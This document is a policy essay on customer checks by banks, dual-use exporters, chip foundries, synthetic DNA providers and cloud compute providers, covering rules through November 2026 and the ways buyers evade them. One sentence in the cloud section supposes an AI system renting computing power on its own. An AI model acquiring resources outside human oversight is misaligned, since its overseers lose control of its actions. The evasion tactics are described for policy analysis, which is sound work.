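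Investigators often use the reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six agencies about their work from 2015 to 2018. Judge and Kashyap report that 72% had used bank reports in existing investigations, and that most respondents at every agency had used them to start or assist new ones. The US tax authority's criminal investigators said in 2023 that over 83% of the cases they had recommended for prosecution in three years had a main suspect with a related filing. This second figure is weaker evidence, because the filing could be a routine report of a large cash deposit that played no part in the case.

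These findings are easier to reconcile if one thinks of the reports as an archive. Ten thousand reports a day are too many to follow up, so they work poorly as alarms and much better as records to search for a known name. False reports then take up little police time, but they leave many innocent people in a government database.

### A bank that did not look

A check can also fail because the bank barely carries it out. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One network deposited large amounts of cash at branches and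 gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Some staff told each other that the deposits looked like money laundering.

The prosecutors mostly blamed the compliance budget, which managers had kept flat while the bank grew. The managers also knew about many of the gaps. This failure is different from the false alarm problem, and better statistics would not have solved it. It is also common. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarizes Nazzari and Reuter's review, reports that virtually every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for violating these rules, and that many of the cases involved the board of directors.

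Fines may deter banks less than their size suggests. In the studies that Nazzari and Reuter reviewed, fines either left a bank's share price unchanged or raised it, perhaps because investors were relieved to see the case end. TD Bank's regulator also capped the size of its American retail business, which probably matters more to shareholders than a fine.

### Customers whom banks turn away

Banks can also protect themselves by refusing anyone who looks risky, a practice known as de-risking. If a small account earns a bank $100 a year and needs a $300 review, the bank loses money on it even if the customer is honest. Judge and Kashyap point out that customer checks raise the profit a bank needs from each customer, so people with little money are more likely to lose access. If the bank with a million customers closed every account that its software flagged, it would turn away 111 honest customers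 for each launderer.

Banks sometimes refuse whole countries or types of business in this way. Migrants who send wages home lose out, because launderers and terrorist groups can use the same transfers and the fees are small. The Global Anticorruption Blog gives the example of South Sudan, which could not comply with the international standards, has had trouble obtaining international finance, and has seen its development assistance cut. The usual estimates of compliance costs leave out this harm.

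De-risking can also make detection worse. A family that still needs to send money abroad may turn to a less careful provider, where honest and criminal transfers mix and banks cannot see them. The bank has reduced its risk, but the authorities may know less than before.

Judge and Kashyap describe a trilemma between effective enforcement, civil liberties and access to financial services. A government could catch more launderers by reading everybody's payments, which would sacrifice civil liberties, or by letting banks drop every awkward customer, which would sacrifice access. They want democratic institutions, rather than technical experts, to settle such conflicts. They also think that the present rules are clearly better than none, and that a government could improve them considerably before facing the hardest choices.

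Most of Judge and Kashyap's eight principles concern where to spend effort. Launderers prefer whichever route is cheap, fast and unlikely to expose them, so regulators gain most by closing the route with the weakest controls. FinCEN told cryptocurrency businesses in 2013 that the rules applied to them, then did little for years to enforce this. The exchange Binance settled with FinCEN and other agencies for more than $4 billion in 2023. By then it had let money flow to terrorists and cybercriminals, according to the Treasury. Judge and Kashyap also suspect that an extra dollar would achieve more if spent on shared public resources, such as a database of company owners, than on compliance inside a bank. American banks spent over $45 billion on compliance in 2022, by one industry estimate.

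Judge and Kashyap also propose that authorities tell banks which reports were useful. In 2022 FinCEN reviewed 7,000 reports and found 454 about transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and people under sanctions. Most of those 454 cited earlier FinCEN guidance, which suggests that banks find more of what investigators want when investigators describe it. Finally, Judge and Kashyap want people less involved in running the system to review all of it periodically. When a new threat appears, these reviewers should ask whether to rebuild part of the system before adding another duty to it.

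### Fewer customers, larger orders

A supplier of expensive specialised goods can check its customers much more easily than a retail bank can. Suppose it has 200 customers and its check wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would get about two false alarms, and could telephone both customers, ask for contracts and visit their premises. If each order is worth $10 million, a $20,000 investigation costs 0.2% of the sale, whereas no bank could spend that much on an ordinary current account.

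The supplier's alerts are not necessarily more accurate. If only one buyer in 10,000 were a front, there would be very few alerts, but nearly all of them would still be false. If two of the 200 buyers were fronts, a check that caught 90% of fronts would be right in nearly half of its alerts. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how common bad buyers are in each field, which regulators often don't know. Missing one bad customer may also do far more harm than missing one launderer, so a 90% catch rate that would satisfy a bank might be too low for a seller of dangerous materials.

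Having few customers to check does not help a seller much against a shell company with convincing papers. The firms that answered Findley, Nielson and Sharman's emails would presumably sell a shell company to someone buying restricted equipment as readily as to a money launderer. A seller that refuses a $10 million order also gives up far more than a bank does when it closes one account.

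## How do sellers of dual-use goods and synthetic DNA check their buyers?

Exporters of dual-use goods have a lighter duty than banks. An American exporter may usually believe a customer until something looks wrong.

Exporters start by checking a buyer's name against the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties. It includes the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that exporters may not supply with American goods or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) encourages exporters to screen every customer against the lists and to research unfamiliar ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*.

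Name screening does little to catch subsidiaries of listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the Entity List has traditionally not restricted a separate, unlisted subsidiary, even if a listed company owned all of it. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by half or more. Unlike a bank's 25% test, this one adds stakes together, so two listed owners with 30% and 20% would bring a foreign company under the rule. American companies are exempt, whoever owns them. BIS soon suspended the rule, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the current trade truce between the United States and China ends.

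Exporters also often ask for an end-use statement, a signed document in which the buyer names the final user, describes the purpose and promises not to pass the goods on. A dishonest buyer will readily sign one, but the statement is still useful because it gives prosecutors a specific lie to prove.

### Red flags and the meaning of "knowledge"

Much of American export law depends on what the seller knew. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and they allow the authorities to infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided the facts. An exporter who suspects that a shipment will end up with a missile programme and decides not to ask is therefore in roughly the same legal position as one who knew.

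BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* turns this standard into a procedure. The exporter first looks for red flags, or warning signs. If it finds none, it has no general duty to verify what the customer says. If it finds one, it has to ask about the use, the user and the destination before selling, and decide whether the answers explain the red flag. If they don't, it should either drop the sale or send the facts to BIS, normally as a licence application, and wait for a response.

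BIS lists 29 red flags. The older ones mostly describe a buyer who does not fit the product, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer who turns down installation and training buyers normally want. Some of the newer ones concern the chip industry. They include a new customer that has the same senior engineers as a company on the Entity List, and a new customer that asks for a part the supplier designed for a customer now on that list. A factory making ordinary chips is also a red flag if a bridge or tunnel connects it to one making advanced chips.

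BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling the sales force to discourage customers from discussing where a product will really go. Such a policy does not protect the company and usually makes its penalty worse. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a firm may be liable because of something a salesperson heard at a trade fair and never passed on.

Exporters differ most from banks in what they must do once they become suspicious. A bank must file a report even if it closes the account, but an exporter can drop the sale and tell nobody, and the buyer can then try a competitor who has not noticed anything. BIS partly makes up for this by sending some sellers letters about particular buyers. The letters generally include tailored red flags to look for, according to BIS guidance. But BIS can only warn sellers about buyers it has heard of, and the seller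 who turned a buyer away may be the only one who could have told it.

In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million over sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. That was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allows. A customer check would not have prevented the violations, because Applied Materials knew who was buying. It had finished the machines in South Korea on the theory that they would then no longer count as American, which BIS rejected.

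### Chips made to a customer's design

A chip foundry has a harder time checking its buyers than most exporters do, because it manufactures other companies' designs and may not know what the designs can do. The designer sends a file, and the foundry uses it to print small rectangles of circuitry, called dies, on silicon. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a finished chip, often with separate memory, and the foundry may never see that chip.

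TSMC, the largest foundry, was found in 2024 to have made parts for an AI processor sold by Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Reuters' *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* reports that a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B matched one ordered by another Chinese company, Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定* reports that a House member at a congressional hearing in July 2026 cited an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about three million AI chips from TSMC.

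The red flags that BIS gave TSMC and other foundries had not helped much. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of a Chinese customer's chip design if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips. But BIS (2025) concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limits. A customer could order dies just below the threshold and have a packager combine them into a more powerful chip. Some contracts barred the foundry from analysing the design file, and a foundry that did read it could still find the chip's performance hard to judge.

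BIS therefore reversed the starting point in January 2025. Under the new rule, a foundry or packager must presume that any logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometre" process or a more advanced one is a restricted data centre chip that needs a licence. (Logic chips process data instead of storing it, and the nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology.) The customer's assurance is no longer enough to rebut this. The rule originally gave the foundry three ways to do so:

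- An approved or authorised company designed the chip.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packager makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit in the second and third cases rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

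A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres has about 18 billion transistors, which is under the limit of 30 billion. A package with two such dies has about 36 billion and exceeds the limit, although it would not have reached the old threshold of 50 billion. The attestation therefore has to come from somebody who has seen the finished package.

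"Approved" designers are companies that the US government has vetted. BIS first listed 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony, along with 24 approved packagers. Others can apply unless they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in China or another embargoed country. "Authorised" designers qualify without this vetting if they are based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent in an embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information for BIS. Authorised status was meant to be temporary, and after a cut-off date a designer keeps it for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date from 13 April to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications.

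Every quarter, foundries must send BIS each authorised designer's name, address and contact person, the products and quantities sold, and a completed vetting form. The form includes questions about whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party is on a restricted list and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any unresolved concern is a red flag. This reporting requirement is much closer to banking rules than ordinary export rules are, because foundries must report on customers who have done nothing suspicious.

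As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorised under this rule, so TSMC would have needed an attestation about the finished chip. A shell company in Taiwan with a well-hidden Chinese owner would be harder to stop, because it could claim authorised status and the foundry would again have to find out who really owned it.

The rule also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Lin and Harithas, one of whom was formerly a lawyer at TSMC, warn that exporters could be refused permission to ship an ordinary chip simply because nobody acceptable will vouch for it. They also doubt that BIS has the capacity to enforce its new rules, and they describe export controls as speed bumps rather than walls. BIS expected only 375 more licence applications a year.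 But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, told Congress at the July 2026 hearing that its staff were overloaded and that it needed many more enforcement officers.

For over a year it was also unclear how much of the rule still applied. The presumption relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation from the same week. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that regulation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that this left doubt about whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, he acknowledged in his letter that foundries had generally kept complying. Kessler maintained in July that making advanced chips for Chinese front companies was already illegal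 and that there was no loophole.

BIS settled most of the argument in November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns rented computing power, formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries now need a licence to ship a restricted chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Attestations about transistor counts no longer help designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, in several other groups of countries, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

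The new version is harder to evade, but it also burdens friendly countries. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorised because Israel is not in the eligible groups. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

### Reading the order as well as the buyer

A company that makes synthetic DNA, usually called a provider, has an advantage over the foundry because it can screen both the order and the customer. The customer sends a sequence of letters, and the provider builds the molecule and posts it back. Researchers order DNA this way to develop vaccines, crops and medicines, but some sequences could help a malicious buyer make a dangerous virus or toxin. Since the provider has the complete design, it can compare the sequence with what scientists already know about pathogens.

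Software first compares the sequence against databases of known organisms and checks whether the closest match is dangerous. Many flagged orders are false alarms, because harmful microbes share much of their DNA with harmless relatives. A biologist therefore reviews the match and judges whether the sequence contributes to disease or has a routine function in the cell.

A synthetic DNA provider verifies the buyer's name, institution and delivery address and screens them against restricted-party lists. This is enough for most orders. If the sequence is a concern, the provider must also establish that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. It may ask what the experiment is for, whether the institution's biosafety committee has approved it and who supervises the work.

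Unlike a bank, which must keep its suspicious activity reports secret, a provider can discuss its concern openly with the customer, so mistakes are easier to correct. A virologist with an approved project can usually show the paperwork, which is harder for someone without a laboratory. If the customer's answers are unconvincing, the provider refuses the order and, under the American guidelines, contacts the FBI. It also keeps records so that investigators can later trace who ordered a sequence.

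The industry wrote much of this procedure itself. Several large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a Harmonized Screening Protocol. It covers both the sequence and the customer, and requires members to keep records for at least eight years. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, but a malicious buyer needs only one provider outside the consortium.

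### Guidance, funding conditions and proposed laws

The US government had published voluntary guidance for providers of synthetic DNA since 2010. In April 2024 the White House science office tied screening to research funding through its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Scientists with federal grants were to buy only from providers that attested to screening their orders and customers, reporting suspicious orders and keeping records. A similar condition applied to the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA. The minimum length of sequence that providers had to screen was to fall from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026.

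Providers without federally funded customers could ignore the Framework, and providers vouched for their own compliance. President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 on biological research sought to close both gaps. It gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the Framework with something "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", and asked for a plan to cover research without federal money. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation, and for a way to let providers share information about suspicious customers. The deadline passed in August 2025 with no replacement, which left laboratories unsure what to follow.

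Congress has considered making screening compulsory, for instance in the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, which did not pass. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose binding duties on sellers of the riskiest biotechnology products, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can take effect. At the end of 2025, the United States, Britain and the EU all had no general law in force requiring DNA providers to screen orders, although other laws, such as export controls and rules on possessing dangerous pathogens, covered some of the same material.

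### What happened when researchers placed test orders

In an early test of sellers' checks, a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short, modified piece of smallpox DNA in 2006 and received it at a home address. The piece was harmless on its own and the industry had no common protocol at the time, so the episode mostly shows how little some sellers checked then.

In a much larger test in 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology coordinated with the FBI and sent disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 providers. Thirty-six of them filled the order. The researchers did not assemble the virus.

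The researchers disguised their orders, so the 95% failure rate applies to buyers who are trying to evade screening. Providers would presumably catch more of the people who order a dangerous sequence openly. Esvelt also has a professional interest in the weaknesses of existing screening systems, because he helped to found SecureDNA, a non-profit that offers a rival one. The result is still bad, because screening is meant to stop determined buyers and the test covered a substantial part of the industry. The shell company experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman had found similar weaknesses in a different trade.

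In a separate study published in *Science* in 2025, Microsoft scientists and several DNA providers tested the screening software. They used AI tools to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins, and found that the programs missed many of the new versions. The developers then updated most of the programs, which caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so it could only predict which ones would have been dangerous. The results are encouraging about how quickly providers can fix a reported weakness, but the study did not examine how they verify customers.

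### Should the law require it?

The argument for compulsory screening is largely about competition. A provider that screens carefully pays for software and reviewers, delays some orders and annoys some customers, who can switch to a provider that asks fewer questions. If all providers have to screen, none loses business by doing so.

The cost of screening DNA orders looks manageable. Suppose a provider fills 10,000 orders a year at an average of $200, and its software flags 2% of them. If an expert spends an hour on each flagged order, at $80 an hour, the reviews cost $16,000, or 0.8% of the provider's $2 million in sales. Free screening software exists, so small firms don't have to build their own. But each review costs 40% of the average order's price, which could tempt a provider to refuse every flagged order. That would hurt honest scientists who study dangerous diseases, much as migrants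 are hurt when banks drop them. A law could reduce this temptation by letting institutions register approved projects in advance.

Nearly every flagged order will also be legitimate. A provider might go for decades without seeing a real attacker, and its reviewers would learn to dismiss flags. Regular test orders from the government would help with this and show whether a provider's attestation was true. They seem to me at least as important as the legal duty itself, since most of the firms that failed in 2023 would probably have called themselves responsible sellers.

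Critics also point out that a buyer can split an order among several providers, much as depositors do in structuring, so that no single provider sees the whole design. Screening shorter sequences makes this harder but causes more false alarms. Sharing records would help more, but providers compete and their customers' designs are often trade secrets, so the shared data would need strong protection. The problem weakens the case for a law that only requires each provider to check its own orders, but it is a poor argument for leaving screening voluntary, because providers who don't screen have nothing useful to share.

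Benchtop synthesisers are a harder problem, because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering from a provider. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine and build screening into its software, as the 2024 Framework intended. But the buyer check covers only the first owner, and the manufacturer may not learn that a machine has a new owner. As these machines improve, providers will handle a smaller share of synthetic DNA, so a law that covered only mail-order DNA would gradually become much less effective.

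## Can cloud and data centre operators identify who is renting AI chips?

A compute provider keeps the machines it rents out, so it can check a customer again every month and stop the service if something looks wrong. The maker of a DNA synthesiser loses that chance when it ships the machine. Egan and Heim based their 2023 proposal on this advantage and argued against simply banning Chinese companies from American clouds. They thought a ban would lose American providers business and push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips or other suppliers. They also considered renting less risky than exporting, because a buyer can secretly pool exported chips.

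### A threshold counted in chip-hours

The proposal would apply full checks only to customers whose total computing reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. That model cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a company buying that much computing could presumably also pay for the paperwork.

Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, rents 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40% of their peak speed, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and Larkfield reaches the 2 × 10^25 threshold after 14 million chip-hours, on day 146. The provider would get one warning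 at 50% of the threshold, on day 73, and another at 80%, on day 117. If Larkfield had not passed the checks by day 146, the provider would have to cut off its access.

The provider can get the chip-hours from its invoices, but it has to assume how busy the chips were. If it assumed they were fully busy, Larkfield would reach the threshold on day 58. A regulator would therefore have to choose one assumption for all providers to use.

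Egan and Heim expect few customers to approach the threshold gradually, because most use far less computing power and the few training the largest models use far more. Someone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to book them in advance through a sales team, so the provider normally knows about the order before the work begins.

The provider would keep a customer file much like a bank's, with the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would record names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number, and check these details against government registers. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it.

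The provider would then compare the file with high-risk profiles written by the government and report any match to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Some parts of a profile are easy to check, such as a name on a sanctions list. Others are circumstantial: a director who holds a post at a research institute in a country of concern, large data flows to such a country, money of unclear origin, or a request for much more computing than today's leading models need. The government could order the provider to pause or end the service.

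Many honest companies would match one of these signs. But so few customers would be above the threshold that an investigator could examine each one closely, which a bank with a million accounts cannot do. Egan and Heim also mention that requiring every large account to belong to a real legal entity would make it harder for an AI system acting on its own to rent computers, a use that has no counterpart in banking.

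### What a provider can infer without reading the customer's work

A provider can partly check a customer's stated purpose without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to classify some kinds of work, and Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the hours used. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of tightly connected chips busy for weeks. Running a finished model for the public can use smaller groups of chips, and demand often rises and falls with the time of day. If Larkfield said it was running a customer service chatbot but ordered 4,000 chips wired together for training, the provider would have a reason to ask questions.

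This classification is still guesswork, and a customer who knows about it can try to evade it, for example by pausing the training run or mixing in other jobs. Heim and colleagues list preventing such evasion as an unsolved problem.

Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware protections to stop the provider from seeing the customer's data. The provider can't tell what the chips are working on, but it still knows how many the customer rents and for how long. Confidential computing therefore interferes little with a scheme based on chip-hours, but much more with a rule that depends on what the computing is for. Heim and colleagues hope that later versions could help oversight by letting a developer prove, without revealing its model, that it had run a certain safety test, for example.

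### American rules before November 2026

The United States first tried to make cloud companies identify their customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers to disguise their attacks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

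In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined the two orders. American cloud providers would have had to run a customer identification programme, identify the beneficial owners of foreign accounts and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could help with malicious hacking. The 2023 order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for such models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and this removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order survived, but it binds no provider until the department issues a final rule.

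Neither order covered American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify American customers who reached the threshold too, since a domestic developer can also train a dangerous model.

Export law was not much help either. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The provider, after all, ships nothing to the customer. A 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention rental. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys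 a New Toaster* (2026).

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published guidance on rented chips. It warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It also told exporters to look more carefully at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 7,000 H100s. The guidance apparently left ordinary Chinese technology companies free to rent chips.

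The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would have given BIS explicit power to license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations, but the Senate did not pass its version. In June, two House members introduced a weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

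### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which binds companies while the public comments on it.

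Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing speed. A company is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted. BIS will judge applications case by case.

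The rule also covers the customer's own customers. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents chips to a Japanese software firm, which uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction covers this arrangement, as well as a customer that merely takes part in the training or supplies AI models to a restricted company. The data centre therefore has to learn about a business relationship it is not part of, and its existing contract with the Japanese firm may give it no right to ask.

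The exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The wording sets no minimum stake, unlike the 25% test banks use, so a data centre may not know whether a Chinese investor with 2% of a customer's shares counts. An exporter can usually believe a buyer until a red flag appears, but this rule treats a missing answer as a red flag. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter is presumed to have "knowledge" of the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

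The duties continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the machines have not moved. According to National Law Review, the exporter must warn the recipient about this at the time of sale.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and points out that data centres must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The rule covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't define the phrase. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Meeting the deadline also depends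 on how quickly BIS processes applications, and its head told Congress in July that its staff were overloaded.

One exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. A data centre can provide computing for these without a licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else and must not generate new content. This is hard to verify from the outside, because a recommender can run on the same chips as a language model and the provider may have promised not to look at the customer's code and data.

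The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have made American providers identify foreign customers who rented those chips. The BIS rule therefore imposes a fairly demanding check on a Malaysian data centre with American chips but no equivalent duty on one in Texas.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

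BIS calculates a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

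Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a restricted company crosses the 12 million threshold with its 758th H100, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers. National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 B300s, would also be enough.

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives the chips' combined peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. At 40% of peak, or 3 × 10^17 operations a second, a company would need about 386 days to complete 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would need about ten and a half years to complete 10^26. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times.

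WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is less than half of the 26.9 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. The threshold is strict for a company that wants to train a leading model from scratch, since few developers would wait ten years. But 750 H100s are enough to adapt an openly published model or run one for many users, so restricted companies can still get a good deal of useful computing under the threshold.

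TPP also differs from Egan and Heim's threshold because it measures computing speed, not the total computing a customer has used. A restricted company that rents 10,000 H100s reaches 13 times the new threshold on its first day, long before it could have trained a large model. A company that rents 700 H100s for five years never reaches the threshold, although it could complete more than 4 × 10^25 operations in that time. A regulator worried about both cases could use both measures, since the provider's invoices contain the information for each.

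The threshold seems inconsistent with another decision from the same year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export H200-class chips to customers in China and began reviewing applications case by case. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. A Chinese company can therefore apply to own such chips at home, where nobody can switch them off, under broadly the same standard of review that now applies to renting them abroad. Egan and Heim's argument would support treating rentals more leniently than ownership.

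### Does BIS have the authority?

The main legal objection to the rule is that BIS has power over exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer is a service. BIS itself took that view in 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The Act did not become law, and BIS now claims much of the same authority without it.

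BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips. The United States has long restricted how foreign owners may use controlled equipment, and has long required a licence from exporters who know about a forbidden use. That argument seems fairly strong when someone ships a chip to a data centre that already serves Chinese customers. It is weaker when the chips arrived lawfully and the operator has only signed a new customer, because the equipment has the same owner and is in the same building as before. It is weaker still for the 90-day licences because, as WilmerHale points out, the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

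BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 restriction. In a statement quoted by Holland & Knight, it says the restriction was never limited to shipments in which a restricted company was the final recipient or end user. According to BIS, the restriction already covered chips that such a company bought, directly or indirectly, and exports to a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Companies that broke the rule, as BIS now reads it, "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier projects "significant but contestable". They are hard to reconcile with Crowell & Moring's account, as recently as January 2026, that BIS did not consider cloud computing an export.

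A court may eventually decide the case, but many data centres will probably comply before then, even if BIS would lose. BIS says that operators who ignore the 90-day deadline may "face future export restrictions", and a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon struggle to compete.

### Ways around the checks

A customer can avoid the threshold by splitting an order among providers, as bank depositors split cash to avoid reporting rules. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of four unconnected data centres, and each rental would stay just below 12 million TPP. If the 3,000 chips worked together perfectly, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 98 days.

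Chips rented from separate providers would not work together perfectly. Chips that train a single large model have to exchange results constantly, which is much slower between distant sites than within one building. Developers therefore prefer a single large cluster, which gives compute providers some protection that banks lack. Other work is easier to divide, including small experiments, running finished models and producing artificial training data. The November rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single whole. That should stop one operator from dividing a customer's work between its own connected sites. The rule's effect is less clear if the customer coordinates work across four rival companies, none of which knows that the others are involved.

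According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also doesn't make clear whether to count several customers together. If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, none of them exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have access to about 19 million TPP.

Providers could catch more splitting if they compared customer lists, but American antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim think this is solvable. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that companies may share information about cyber threats, and they could publish similar guidance for compute. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Or each provider could report to the government, which would do the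 matching, much as FinCEN can connect reports from several banks.

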